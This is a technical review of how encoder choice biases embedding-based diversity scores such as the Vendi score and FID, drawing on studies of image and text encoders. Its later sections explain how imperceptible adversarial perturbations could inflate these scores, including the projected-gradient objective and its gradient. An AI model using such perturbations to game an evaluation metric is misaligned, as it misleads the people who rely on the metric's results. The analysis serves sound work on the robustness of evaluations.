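A reader would find about two different ideas in the second kind of set, yet its word-overlap score stays close to the maximum. Its SimCSE score drops by a fifth, so the sentence encoder is clearly better at recognising paraphrases. It gives no protection against shuffled words, though. Shuffling turns sentences into gibberish without adding any idea, and both scores go up slightly.

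Zhang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. It rated each set from 1 to 5, and they averaged five ratings. They then counted how often the Vendi score and the judge scored the same set in a pair higher, leaving out pairs with nearly equal ratings. For sentences from GPT-4-turbo, the word-overlap version agreed with the judge in 49.0% of pairs, about what chance would give, while the SimCSE version agreed in 79.3%.

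Most of that difference comes from defective sentences. Among pairs of well-formed sets, the word-overlap version agreed with the judge in 73.4% of cases and the other version in 77.7%. Among pairs where both sets were shuffled or nonsensical, the figures were 28.8% and 80.6%, so the word-overlap version picked the wrong set far more often than the right one. On ComVE, a different task where models explain why a statement makes no sense, the two versions did about equally well (77.0% and 76.8%).

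The figures for defective sentences are also the least certain. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge against five trained annotators, who agreed with it 80.6% of the time on average, but all 70 pairs in this check consisted of well-formed sentences. They had also sensibly told the judge, GPT-4o, not to count nonsense as real diversity, a rule that the Vendi score cannot apply. For fluent text, the evidence supports a modest advantage for the sentence encoder. The large advantage appears on odd text, which is rare in ordinary use but more likely when a generator is trained to raise the score.

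### EmbDivBench with four encoders

Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures on EmbDivBench, a benchmark that needs no judge because its datasets are built so that their correct order is known in advance. For the Wikipedia sentences, each sentence's category is the topic of its article, and the topics are grouped into broader domains such as the humanities or engineering. To increase disparity, they keep the number of topics at 50 but draw them from more domains, assuming that topics from different domains lie further apart.

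The order is only as reliable as these labels. One author read 750 of the sentences and found that 17.9% had no clear connection to their topic. One filed under "Prisons", for example, was about where an inventor had studied. The share was about the same at every level of diversity, so these sentences probably make all the datasets noisier without changing their order. Wikipedia's domains are also an imperfect guide to distance, since "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" are close in meaning but belong to different domains.

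For their main results, Su and colleagues encoded the sentences with MiniLM, a small encoder with 384 coordinates, trained to place sentences of similar meaning together. They repeated the test with two much larger encoders, Qwen3 and E5, each with 4,096 coordinates, and with the style encoder from the essay comparison.

With the style encoder, the measures could not track differences in subject matter. Su and colleagues expected this, as would anyone who knew the encoder's purpose. But the calculation still runs and returns a plausible number, so a user who picked the wrong encoder could not tell from the score.

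The differences among the three semantic encoders are more surprising, since all three are meant to capture meaning. They are clearest for mean pairwise distance, which was weak at ranking datasets by variety and by balance with MiniLM but did reasonably well at both with Qwen3. With E5, which is about as large as Qwen3, it was strong on balance but weak on variety. Su and colleagues leave explaining these differences to future work. They advise against using the measure, but a researcher who had tested it only with Qwen3 might have recommended it.

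The encoder also affected which measure Su and colleagues recommend for disparity. They report rank correlations over five datasets, so a measure that swaps two adjacent datasets and ranks the rest correctly scores 0.9. Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to all the other items are spread, scored 0.80 with MiniLM but fell to 0.50 with Qwen3. MST Dispersion, the total length of the shortest set of links that connects all the embeddings, scored 0.68 with MiniLM. Averaged over the three semantic encoders, MST Dispersion scored 0.70 and Graph Entropy 0.61, so they recommend MST Dispersion, but warn that it is still not reliable.

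Su and colleagues sort the measures into four families by type of calculation, and the families came out in the same order with all three semantic encoders. Disparity also remained the hardest property to rank. Graph Entropy, the Vendi score and one other measure had ranked the artificial vectors almost perfectly whatever the number of coordinates. Of these three, the Vendi score did second best on the Wikipedia sentences, behind Graph Entropy, when averaged over the semantic encoders. It ranked below second among all 21 measures, and with MiniLM at least two measures outside this group did better than the Vendi score.

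Most measures reached higher correlations when computed with Qwen3 than with MiniLM. This may mean that Qwen3 represents meaning better, but the construction of the benchmark could also favour it. Su and colleagues used Qwen3 embeddings to choose domains and topics whose names were far apart. The names are therefore well separated in Qwen3's space by design, but the topics may not be as well separated in another encoder's.

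### Human judgements of image sets

The largest comparison of encoders with people is the Google DeepMind study of image generators by Albuquerque and colleagues, with 24,591 annotations from 20 annotators. It starts from the premise that a question about diversity needs both a concept and an attribute, such as apples and their colour.

In a first test, Albuquerque and colleagues generated images of controlled variety, and people's answers were much better when the attribute was named. For flowers and colour, one set showed roses in different colours and another showed different kinds of red flowers, so the expected answer was the roses. When annotators also counted the variants in each set before comparing them, their final answers closely matched their counts (a correlation of 0.88), so they seem to have based their answers on those counts.

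In the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues used 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute. A language model had proposed the pairs, and the researchers removed five that seemed ambiguous. Five generators, Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1, each produced 20 images per prompt, which the researchers combined at random into sets of eight. Five annotators judged each comparison, which showed two sets from different generators side by side. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of generators (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 came out best, in that neither was significantly worse than any other generator.

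They then scored the same sets using the Vendi score with five encoders. DINOv2 and two image classifiers, Inception and ViT, use only the image. The other two, CLIP and PaLI, combine the image with a text, so they can take the attribute into account. As a simpler method, they also counted how many different words PaLI produced when asked about the attribute in each image.

#### Agreement on single comparisons

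In comparisons that the annotators didn't call a tie, the Vendi score matched their choice about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rate did not differ significantly between encoders. The annotators agreed well with each other, so their inconsistency can't explain much of the remaining 35%.

Agreement rose to about 80% in the comparisons where the annotators' counts differed by more than four, for example seven colours in one set and two in the other. These made up about 24% of the data. The score therefore works fairly well when the difference would be obvious to most people, and considerably less well on the other three-quarters. It was also poor at recognising ties. Albuquerque and colleagues tested whether sets that people judged equally diverse had similar scores. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and no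 encoder reached 0.6.

The best encoder depended on whether the images came from controlled sets or from real generators. On the controlled sets, ViT agreed best with the expected answers and Inception did poorly. On real generator output, Inception had the highest accuracy, although its lead was clear only in the comparisons with a large gap. Albuquerque and colleagues think this is because generators mostly lack diversity in a simple way, by producing nearly the same picture repeatedly, and Inception features are good at detecting that. The controlled sets require ignoring one obvious difference, such as the kind of flower, to judge another.

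Naming the attribute helped people a lot but did little for the encoders that accept text. Albuquerque and colleagues prompted PaLI and CLIP with questions about the attribute, the object, both, and something unrelated ("Where is the Eiffel Tower?"). The relevant questions did not consistently work better than the unrelated one. These embeddings seem to depend almost entirely on the image, so a user who names the attribute may wrongly believe that the score measures it.

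A method without embeddings did better on the controlled sets. Albuquerque and colleagues showed both sets to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, named the attribute, and asked it to count the variants in each and compare. Its answers matched the expected ones more often than the human annotators' answers did.

#### Agreement on the ranking of generators

The choice of encoder mattered much less for ranking generators, which is usually what a laboratory wants to do. Albuquerque and colleagues compared the five generators using the Vendi score with each encoder and report that no encoder reversed the conclusions from the human comparisons. With Inception and PaLI, Imagen 3, Flux 1.1 and DALL-E 3 all scored significantly higher than Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2. None of those three scored significantly lower than either of the other two with any encoder.

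The encoders differed on which gaps were significant. With Inception, Imagen 3 scored as more diverse than Flux 1.1, but with PaLI and a question about the attribute, the two were level. ViT was the only encoder with which Imagen 3 scored significantly below another generator, although ViT had agreed best with the expected answers on the controlled sets. The scores also showed a difference between DALL-E 3 and Muse 2.2 that the human comparisons had not. This may reflect a real difference that people missed, the different statistical test used for the scores, or an error that the encoders share.

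A score that disagrees with people in a third of comparisons can still rank generators correctly when its results are averaged over many comparisons. Suppose people prefer generator A's set to generator B's in 60% of comparisons, and the score matches their preference 65% of the time, whichever generator they prefer. The score is then higher for A in 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of comparisons. Over a thousand comparisons, A would win about 530 to 470, which is usually enough to put the two in the right order.

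This works only if the errors are as likely to favour one generator as the other. If B's images had more varied backgrounds, and the encoder counted backgrounds when people had been asked about colour, the errors would favour B in nearly every comparison. A larger sample would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain. None of the five generators in the study was trained to raise a Vendi score, and they apparently did not differ enough in such ways to reverse the ranking.

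## Which features encoders over-weight and which they miss

Varied backgrounds can earn exactly the same diversity score as varied subjects, and a simple model shows when this happens. Suppose each picture has a subject and a background, and the encoder's similarity for two pictures is a weighted average:

$$s=w\,c+(1-w)\,b$$

Suppose the similarity of two pictures is wc + (1 − w)b, where c is the similarity of their subjects, b is the similarity of their backgrounds, and w is the weight of the subject, between 0 and 1. The background stands for any nuisance feature. Ten pictures of one subject on ten unrelated backgrounds have c = 1 and b = 0, so every pair has a similarity of w. Ten pictures of unrelated subjects on one background have c = 0 and b = 1, so every pair has a similarity of 1 − w.

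| Ten pictures | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject, ten backgrounds | 1.65 | 5.35 | 9.64 |
| Ten subjects, one background | 9.64 | 5.35 | 1.65 |

At w = 0.5 both sets have a Vendi score of 5.35, although the top row has one subject and the bottom row has ten. At w = 0.1 the top row scores higher, which is the wrong order for someone who wants different subjects.

The formula holds exactly if the embedding stores the subject and the background in separate coordinates. Let the vector u describe the subject and v the background, both of length 1, and let the embedding be (√w u, √(1−w) v). The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then

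$$w\,(u\cdot u')+(1-w)\,(v\cdot v')$$

The weight w is therefore the share of the embedding's squared length that describes the subject. At w = 0.5 the two sets get the same score whatever the bandwidth or the order q, because every pair has the same similarity in both sets. Real embeddings don't separate features this neatly, and the weight of the background may differ between dogs and chairs. The model is still useful for working out which way a bias moves the score.

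### Settings and colours

*Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2024) compared two sets of 200 pictures of cats and dogs generated by DALL-E 3. One set showed many breeds in similar situations, such as reading a text, and the other showed the same breeds on many different occasions. The Vendi score and the order-2 score both rated the second set as more diverse. That ranking might suit someone who wanted pictures for an advertising campaign, but it would be wrong for someone who wanted many breeds.

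The same paper reports Vendi scores for computer-drawn scenes of simple solids in several colours. The score was 5.93 for scenes with only one kind of shape, 7.03 with two kinds and 9.46 with three. The scores rise with the number of shapes, as they should, but a user interested in shapes would have counted one, two and three. Most of the 5.93 must come from other differences between the scenes, such as colour and arrangement.

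### ImageNet classes

The Inception features that Friedman and Dieng used for images come from a classifier trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best evidence on what these features represent comes from research on a different score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones by comparing the means and covariances of their Inception features, and a lower value is better.

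*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) mapped which parts of a picture affect FID most. In portraits, these parts were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so FID's classifier responded to other things it could recognise, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. In pictures of cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the parts that mattered most were mainly on the cat.

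They then tested how far FID could fall without any change to the pictures. They generated 250,000 candidates for each of five datasets and selected 50,000 to minimise FID. They also computed the distance with features from other encoders, which they had not used for the selection.

| Features used for the distance | Reduction after selection |
|---|---|
| Inception | 42% to 72% |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 17% to 42% |
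| SwAV, trained without labels | 6% to 17% |
| CLIP | 4% to 11% |

The selected pictures did not look clearly better, even though a 60% reduction would normally count as a breakthrough. SwAV and CLIP also showed reductions, though smaller ones, so the pictures may have improved slightly. Most of the 60% reduction came from matching how often certain ImageNet classes appeared.

This can also happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier to train a generator called Projected FastGAN and compared its portraits with StyleGAN2's. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted. An earlier study of human preferences had also found its faces less diverse.

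These results are for FID, which isn't a diversity score, so they don't show how wrong a Vendi score would be. But a Vendi score computed with Inception uses the same features, so it might well be higher for ten portraits of one person in different hats and ties than for portraits of ten plainly dressed people. None of these experiments tested that.

Some later work kept FID and added a check. For example, *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) recomputed its results with SwAV features because its method used an ImageNet-related network, and the improvements remained.

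Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 after comparing FID-style distances with the judgements of over 1,000 people. Those people judged whether single images looked real, so the experiment supports DINOv2 for measuring realism but gives little direct evidence about diversity. When Albuquerque and colleagues later tested diversity itself, Inception did at least as well as DINOv2 on the output of real generators.

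### Words printed on pictures

CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, responds strongly to words that appear inside a picture. Ospanov and colleagues took photographs from ten ImageNet classes and printed a random class name on each one, so a photograph of a church might carry the words "golf ball". When they grouped the photographs by the main directions of variation in CLIP's embeddings, the groups matched the printed words instead of the objects. The Vendi score is computed from how variation is divided among such directions, so for these photographs it would largely measure the variety of the printed words.

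Scendi's developers also printed the words "cassette player" on photographs from all ten classes, then computed several diversity scores as they added classes to the set. The Vendi score followed the number of classes much less closely than Scendi, which removes the part of an embedding that a given text can predict. Although the ten classes were equally common, CLIP classified 78.7% of the photographs as "cassette player" and none as "dog" or "church".

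Here the bias makes the score too low, because all the photographs share a feature with a large weight. Different words on similar photographs should make it too high. If printed words have a weight of 0.8 and the object has 0.2, ten different objects with the same words would score 2.38, while ten copies of one photograph with ten unrelated labels would score 8.80. Ospanov and colleagues' results with random labels suggest that CLIP would separate these copies, although they did not score copies of a single photograph. The same problem could affect collections of posters, packaging or photographs with watermarks.

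### The length of texts

Length can affect text scores regardless of content. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) overturns an earlier finding by the same author that discussions on Reddit had become more alike. A placebo that kept the length of every comment but discarded its content reproduced the finding, so a change in length was enough to explain it. Encoders designed for whole sentences reduced the problem but did not remove it. With one of them, mpnet, the uncorrected similarities still showed a significant shift.

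One way this can happen is through averaging. Some encoders compute a vector for each word and take the mean. Suppose each word vector has a part that all words share, with squared length 1, and an individual part with squared length 10 that is unrelated from word to word. Averaging L words leaves the shared part unchanged and reduces the squared length of the individual part to 10/L. The similarity of two texts of L words is then about

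$$s=\frac{1}{1+10/L}$$

Texts of 10 words have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and a set of ten scores 5.35. For texts of 100 words, the similarity is 0.91 and a set of ten scores 1.59. The longer texts look more uniform even though every word is unrelated to every other. Real texts aren't random words, and encoders trained on sentences don't just average word vectors, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect.

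*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examined 31 studies that used embedding similarity to measure diversity or its loss, and rated how exposed each was to the effect of text length. Five studies took their embeddings from general language models instead of sentence encoders, and four of them had medium or higher exposure. One compared admission essays written by people and by models. Twelve studies followed texts over time, and none of those that could be checked adjusted the similarity for length.

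A study's conclusion can still be right when its exposure is high. In one study, stories written with AI assistance were 10% to 17% longer, which could have made them look more alike. After a correction for length, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations remained. This gives the original conclusion some support, but the p-value of 0.06 just misses the usual threshold for significance.

Researchers sometimes subtract the average embedding to remove what all texts share, but this can inflate diversity scores. If two texts are both close to the average, the vectors that remain are very short. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only their directions, which may be mostly noise. Two nearly identical texts can then appear unrelated.

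*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concludes that length alone is unlikely to change cosine similarity much. It tested 4,410 texts, measuring the length of each relative to the original text. No coordinate of the embedding had a correlation with length above 0.45, and the correlations were centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

That conclusion is reasonable for texts of similar length, but the figures don't show that length has no effect. In 4,410 independent texts, chance alone would give the correlations between length and the coordinates a standard deviation of only about 0.015. A standard deviation of 0.2 means that length accounts for about 4% of a coordinate's variance on average. Cosine similarity combines all the coordinates, so many weak correlations could still matter when one group of texts is much longer than another.

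Limiting text length avoids most of the difficulty. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked people to write stories of 250 to 350 words or product pitches of 100 to 125 words, with or without an AI assistant. When analyzing how drafts changed over time, they excluded stories under 200 words and pitches under 75 because embeddings of short drafts may be unstable or biased.

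In a comparison of the finished texts using seven encoders, some of them intended to represent style, texts written with AI were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 tests. The length limits were narrow, so differences in length are unlikely to explain the greater similarity.

### Style and facts

*Focus On Facts* (2026) tested whether a text encoder responds more to style or to facts. Each of its 8,327 test cases had an original text and two altered versions. One kept the facts but was longer and written in a different style. The other was a near copy with altered facts. Before special training, the encoder rated the version with altered facts as closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. That version's average similarity to the original was 0.992, compared with 0.827 for the restyled version.

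At these similarities, the Vendi score would count an original and a restyled version as 1.34 items, and an original and a version with different facts as 1.03. A newspaper that wants different accounts of an event would need the pair with different facts to score higher.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the restyled version changed much more of the text, and part of the difference came from its greater length. An encoder used to find copied text should also rate a near-copy as very similar. But a diversity score would use the same similarities whatever the user wanted, and here the change of style lowers similarity 21 times as much as the change of facts.

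If authors tend to write about different subjects, a style encoder can tell them apart by subject without representing style at all. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style encoders, therefore keeps the topic the same where possible, so that encoders that depend on meaning do worse. If an encoder hasn't been tested this way, a high "style" score for a collection of essays may partly reflect their subjects.

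### How training determines the weights

An encoder gives a large share of its embedding to features that help with its training task. In the two-part model, the shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one feature leaves less for the others.

An ImageNet classifier only needs features that help it choose among the ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that Inception's features are one simple calculation away from its class scores and can leave out anything that does not help with classification. They also cite earlier findings that such classifiers depend more on texture than on shape. A difference in surface pattern, such as fur or brickwork, may therefore change the embedding more than a difference in shape.

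Stein and colleagues compared encoders with different training tasks by mapping which parts of a picture affected an FID-style distance most.

| Encoder | Training task | What mattered most in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | choosing an ImageNet class | often a single object |
| CLIP | matching pictures with texts | the few main objects |
| MAE | filling in hidden parts of a picture | textures and shapes across the picture |
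| DINOv2 | learning from pictures without labels | the overall structure, including the main objects |

They suggest that CLIP concentrates on main objects because captions rarely describe textures or fine details. Captions probably also repeat words visible in a picture, which would explain why printed words affect CLIP so strongly. These encoders differ in design and training data as well as task, so the table alone can't prove that the task is responsible.

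*Focus On Facts* provides more direct evidence, because it changed the training of one encoder and tested it on the same kind of cases. After training that favoured facts over style, the average similarity was 0.982 for the restyled version and 0.950 for the version with altered facts, so altering the facts now lowered similarity almost three times as much as changing the style. Length no longer had much influence either. Further training can therefore reverse which feature dominates in an existing encoder.

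The retrained encoder would be a good choice for a newspaper comparing reports, but a poor one for a writing teacher who wants to know whether students have developed different styles.

### Differences that encoders miss

An encoder can also give nearly the same embedding to items that users consider different. If it gives a feature no weight, ten items that differ only in that feature get a diversity score of 1, whatever the kernel.

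Some training methods create such blind spots on purpose, because they help with recognising objects. These methods change a picture, for example by cropping it, and train the encoder to give both versions similar embeddings. Stein and colleagues note that encoders trained this way tend to become insensitive to the changes used. If those included colour changes, ten cars in ten colours might score little higher for diversity than ten copies of one car.

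A Gaussian kernel with a small bandwidth can make a feature count even when the encoder gives it very little weight, but it also magnifies all the other features. In the test of facts and style, the encoder gave the version with altered facts a similarity of 0.992. A bandwidth of about 0.11 would lower this to 0.5, so the two texts would score 1.75. It would also lower the restyled version's similarity to almost 0, so that version would count as a completely different text.

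### When a score favours the wrong set

With either error alone, the score may still rise when real variety does. Suppose the subject has a weight of only 0.1, but all the pictures a generator can make have the same background. Ten subjects then score 1.65 and one subject scores 1. The score for ten subjects is far too low, but the generator can still raise its score only by varying the subject.

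If subject and background each have a weight of 0.5, ten pictures, each with a different subject and background, score 10. Ten pictures of one subject on ten different backgrounds score 5.35. The score overweights backgrounds, but losing the variety of subjects still lowers it by 4.65.

With a weight of 0.1 for the subject and 0.9 for the background, pictures of one subject on ten backgrounds score 9.64, and using ten subjects as well adds only 0.36. If unusual subjects come out badly more often, a user who selects pictures for both diversity and quality may therefore end up with one familiar subject in many places. That set has a higher diversity score than a set of ten subjects on one background, even though the user would have preferred the ten subjects.

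Stein and colleagues found a real case in which less varied pictures had a higher diversity score. They studied DiT, which generates pictures of a requested ImageNet class, at two levels of guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the request. With stronger guidance, the pictures within each class looked more alike, and the average Vendi score per class was lower with every encoder. But the Vendi score for all the classes together was higher with almost every encoder.

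They explain that the overall score mostly measures differences between classes. An example with ten classes of ten pictures, using made-up similarities, shows how the two scores can move in opposite directions.

| | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within a class | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Similarity between classes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score of each class | 4.24 | 3.24 |
| Score of all 100 pictures | 29.6 | 30.9 |

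Strong guidance makes the pictures in each class more alike but moves the classes further apart, and the second effect is large enough to raise the overall score. The user chose the classes, so the generator gets credit for variety that was already in the requests. Tuning guidance to maximise the overall score would therefore favour the strong setting and reduce variety within each class, which is the part the generator controls.

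## How imperceptible perturbations raise a score

A faint pattern can move an embedding a long way because an encoder adds up small effects from every pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding were a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size and mixed signs. If someone changes every value by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction raises the sum, all 150,528 effects add up. If the directions are random, most effects cancel, and the total is typically about as large as 388 of them (the square root of 150,528). The deliberate pattern therefore moves the coordinate about 388 times as far as random noise of the same strength, while looking just as faint.

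Real encoders aren't weighted sums, but they behave roughly like one for small enough changes to a picture. This is also why an encoder's robustness to ordinary image damage is weak evidence of its robustness to aimed changes. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, put a simple classifier on top of DINOv2's embeddings. Its accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary photographs, 95.8% after JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring. Perturbations aimed at the classifier reduced its accuracy to 0% while changing the pictures by only about 1% of the range from black to white. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports the same contrast for DINOv2.

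### The objective and its gradient

Let x be a picture and f the encoder. Someone who wants to inflate the score makes n copies of x and adds a pattern δᵢ to copy i. The problem is then

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \text{VS}(K),\qquad K_{ij}=k\big(f(x+\delta_i),\,f(x+\delta_j)\big),\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The last condition means that no brightness value changes by more than ε. Researchers often set ε to 4/255 or 8/255, where 1/255 is the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and treat such changes as imperceptible.

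To solve the problem, an optimizer needs to know how the score responds to each brightness value. It works backwards from the score. A small change dλₘ in each eigenvalue changes the score by

$$d\,\text{VS}=-\text{VS}\sum_m \log\lambda_m\,d\lambda_m$$

The eigenvalues sum to 1, and −log λ is largest for the smallest eigenvalue, so the score rises when weight moves from the large eigenvalue to the small ones.

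Let vₘ be the eigenvector of length 1 that belongs to λₘ. If the similarity of copies i and j changes by a small amount, λₘ changes by 2vₘᵢvₘⱼ/n times that amount. The remaining link, from similarities to pixels, goes through the encoder. Let zᵢ = f(x + δᵢ), and let Jᵢ be the table of derivatives that records how every coordinate of zᵢ responds to every brightness value. Putting the links together gives

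$$\frac{\partial\,\text{VS}}{\partial\delta_i}=\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(-\frac{2\,\text{VS}}{n}\sum_m\log\lambda_m\,v_{mi}v_{mj}\Big)\,J_i^{\top}\,\frac{\partial k(z_i,z_j)}{\partial z_i}$$

Anyone who has the encoder's weights can compute all of this automatically with standard software, and the weights of DINOv2 and CLIP are public. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction of the gradient, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. In their attack, Pulfer and colleagues used 50 steps.

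The method fails if it starts from exact copies, because all similarities are then at their maximum and the gradient is zero. Adding a little random noise to each copy is enough to avoid this.

### Why near-duplicates gain most

For two items with similarity s, the gradient of the score with respect to s is

$$\frac{d\,\text{VS}}{ds}=-\frac{\text{VS}}{2}\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

Its size grows without limit as s approaches 1, and so does the average gain per unit of dissimilarity (1 − s).

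| Similarity | Vendi score | Gain over identical items | Gain per unit of dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.004 | 0.004 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.032 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.220 | 0.220 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.755 | 0.755 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Perturbations have to move the embeddings far to raise the order-1 score substantially. When the angle between two embeddings is small, their cosine dissimilarity grows with the square of the angle, so the first few degrees produce very little of it. For two copies, an angle of 8 degrees gives a similarity of 0.99 and raises the score by 0.032, while 60 degrees gives a similarity of 0.5 and raises it by 0.755. A hundred copies with pairwise similarities of 0.99 score only 1.11.

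The advantage of near-duplicates depends on the order of the score. At order 2 they have none, because the gain per unit of dissimilarity is 1.0 at a similarity of 0.99 and 1.2 at 0.5. At order 0.1 their advantage is much larger than at order 1.

### Attacks on image scores from 2017 to 2022

The closest precedent, *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017), predates the Vendi score. *NAG* trained a network to produce perturbations that fool an image classifier. Each perturbation could change a pixel value by at most 10 steps out of 255, which the paper called quasi-imperceptible. The training objective included a diversity term that rewarded a large cosine distance between the classifier's outputs for two copies of the same photograph, each with a different perturbation. This is nearly the problem above with n = 2, except that the outputs were class probabilities and each perturbation had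 to work on many photographs.

In one example, the classifier GoogLeNet gave four different labels to four perturbed copies of a single photograph. The Inception Score, an older measure for image generators, is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. Four identical pictures have an Inception Score of 1. If GoogLeNet's four labels were confident, the same formula applied to its output would give the four perturbed copies a score of nearly 4.

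Mopuri and colleagues also counted how many labels covered 95% of the predictions for 50,000 perturbed photographs. Raising the weight of the diversity term from 0.1 to 10 increased the count from 253 to 348, but the share of photographs with a changed label fell from 89% to 76%. These counts are weak evidence of inflation, because the original photographs were spread evenly over 1,000 classes and the perturbations made the labels less varied. The perturbations made labels more varied only in the single-photograph example.

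In *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018) exploited the fact that FID compares only the mean and covariance of embeddings. They found the two main directions of variation in the embeddings of handwritten digits and swapped the digits' standardized positions along them. The mean and covariance stayed the same, so FID remained 0 even though the individual embeddings were completely different. They then built images to match the new embeddings. Many of these images resembled more than one digit and were hard to read, but their FID was 72.8, about the same as the 73.1 for clearly better digits from a generator.

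The result is limited because neither FID was good compared with the 22.0 for real training digits, the encoder was a small network with two convolutional layers, and the changes were plainly visible. It still shows that a summary formula can miss large differences even when the embeddings contain them.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, used small perturbations to worsen the Inception Score and FID of real photographs. To lower the Inception Score, they made the classifier's prediction for each photograph uncertain. To raise FID, they moved each embedding as far as possible from its original position.

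| Images | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 250.7 | 0 |
| Same photographs, changes up to 0.005 | 3.1 | 3,013 |
| Same photographs, changes up to 0.01 | 2.9 | 7,929 |
| Noise images built to score well | 136.8 | 1.05 |

A change of 0.01 is 1% of the brightness range. The imperceptible changes lowered the Inception Score. The high score of 136.8 came from images that look like random noise, so the experiment didn't raise a diversity-related score invisibly. It did show how far faint changes can move Inception embeddings, which an attack on the Vendi Score would also rely on.

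### Attacks on encoders and similarity measures

Later attacks directly targeted the measured similarity of two pictures. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested measures used to decide which of two pictures is closer to a third. One was LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features. Changing one pixel reversed the result of one version of LPIPS in 82% of cases. *R-LPIPS* (2023) raised the LPIPS distance between a photograph and its perturbed copy above 0.5 for nearly all test images, with changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value.

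DreamSim, which learned from human judgements of similarity, is no less vulnerable to such perturbations. *LipSim* (2023) measured the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of squared changes to pixel values. DreamSim's agreement with people halved at a size of 0.5 and fell to zero at 2.0. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, a perturbation of size 2.0 changes each pixel value by little more than one brightness step.

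*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) repeated such tests with a limit of 4/255. DreamSim matched human judgments on 96.2% of comparisons before the attack and 0.5% after it. DINO fell from 90.2% to 1.1%, and a version of CLIP from 87.2% to 0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack reversed almost every comparison. But these percentages don't measure how far the embeddings moved, because a slight shift can reverse the order of two candidates that are about equally close.

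Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 and reduced the similarity between a photograph's original and perturbed embeddings from 1 to −0.8, with an average change to the photograph of about 1% of the brightness range. They subtracted the average embedding before computing similarity, so the ordinary cosine similarity may have fallen less. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), which used a similar attack, calls DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable".

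### From these attacks to the Vendi score

Nobody appears to have published a direct attack on the Vendi score, so its weakness to imperceptible perturbations is an inference from its components. The inference is strong for two pictures. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder's second-to-last layer instead of the last, the similarity of the final embeddings fell to about 0. At that similarity, a photograph and its perturbed copy would score 2, the maximum for two images. The stronger attack, with a similarity of −0.8, would score only 1.38. The eigenvalues would be 0.9 and 0.1, because the formula counts opposite embeddings as partly redundant. An optimizer that maximized the Vendi score would therefore stop when the two embeddings were at right angles, where their similarity is 0.

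A larger set scores high only if its copies move away from the original in different directions. Suppose ten copies each keep a similarity of 0.5 to the original. If they all move the same way, their embeddings coincide and the set scores 1. If their movements are unrelated, every pair has a similarity of 0.25 and the set scores 8.3. The FID attack by Alfarra and colleagues pushed each photograph away from its own starting point without requiring different directions, so it doesn't show which of these would happen.

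A simple way to spread out the embeddings of ten copies of one photograph is to use targeted attacks. An attacker could pick ten unrelated photographs and move each copy's embedding towards a different one. To the extent that this works, the copies would score like the ten unrelated photographs. Croce and colleagues used a targeted attack against a filter for sexual images that finds the most similar labelled picture. With changes of at most 8/255, 89.0% of unsafe images ended up closest to a safe one under CLIP, compared with 0.2% before. This shows that an attack can move embeddings to a chosen region, but not that one photograph can reach a hundred different regions equally well.

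The Vendi score includes no other check that would detect such an attack. Reporting FID as well might expose a crude attack that pushes embeddings into regions where no real photographs are embedded, but it would be less useful against a targeted attack, which pushes them toward the embeddings of real photographs.

Pulfer and colleagues say that their perturbations stop working when the picture is resized or flipped, so an evaluator who resizes pictures before encoding them might remove the effect by accident. But an attacker who knows about the resizing can include it when calculating the perturbation, since gradients pass through it too.

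### Useful features or a fault of the model

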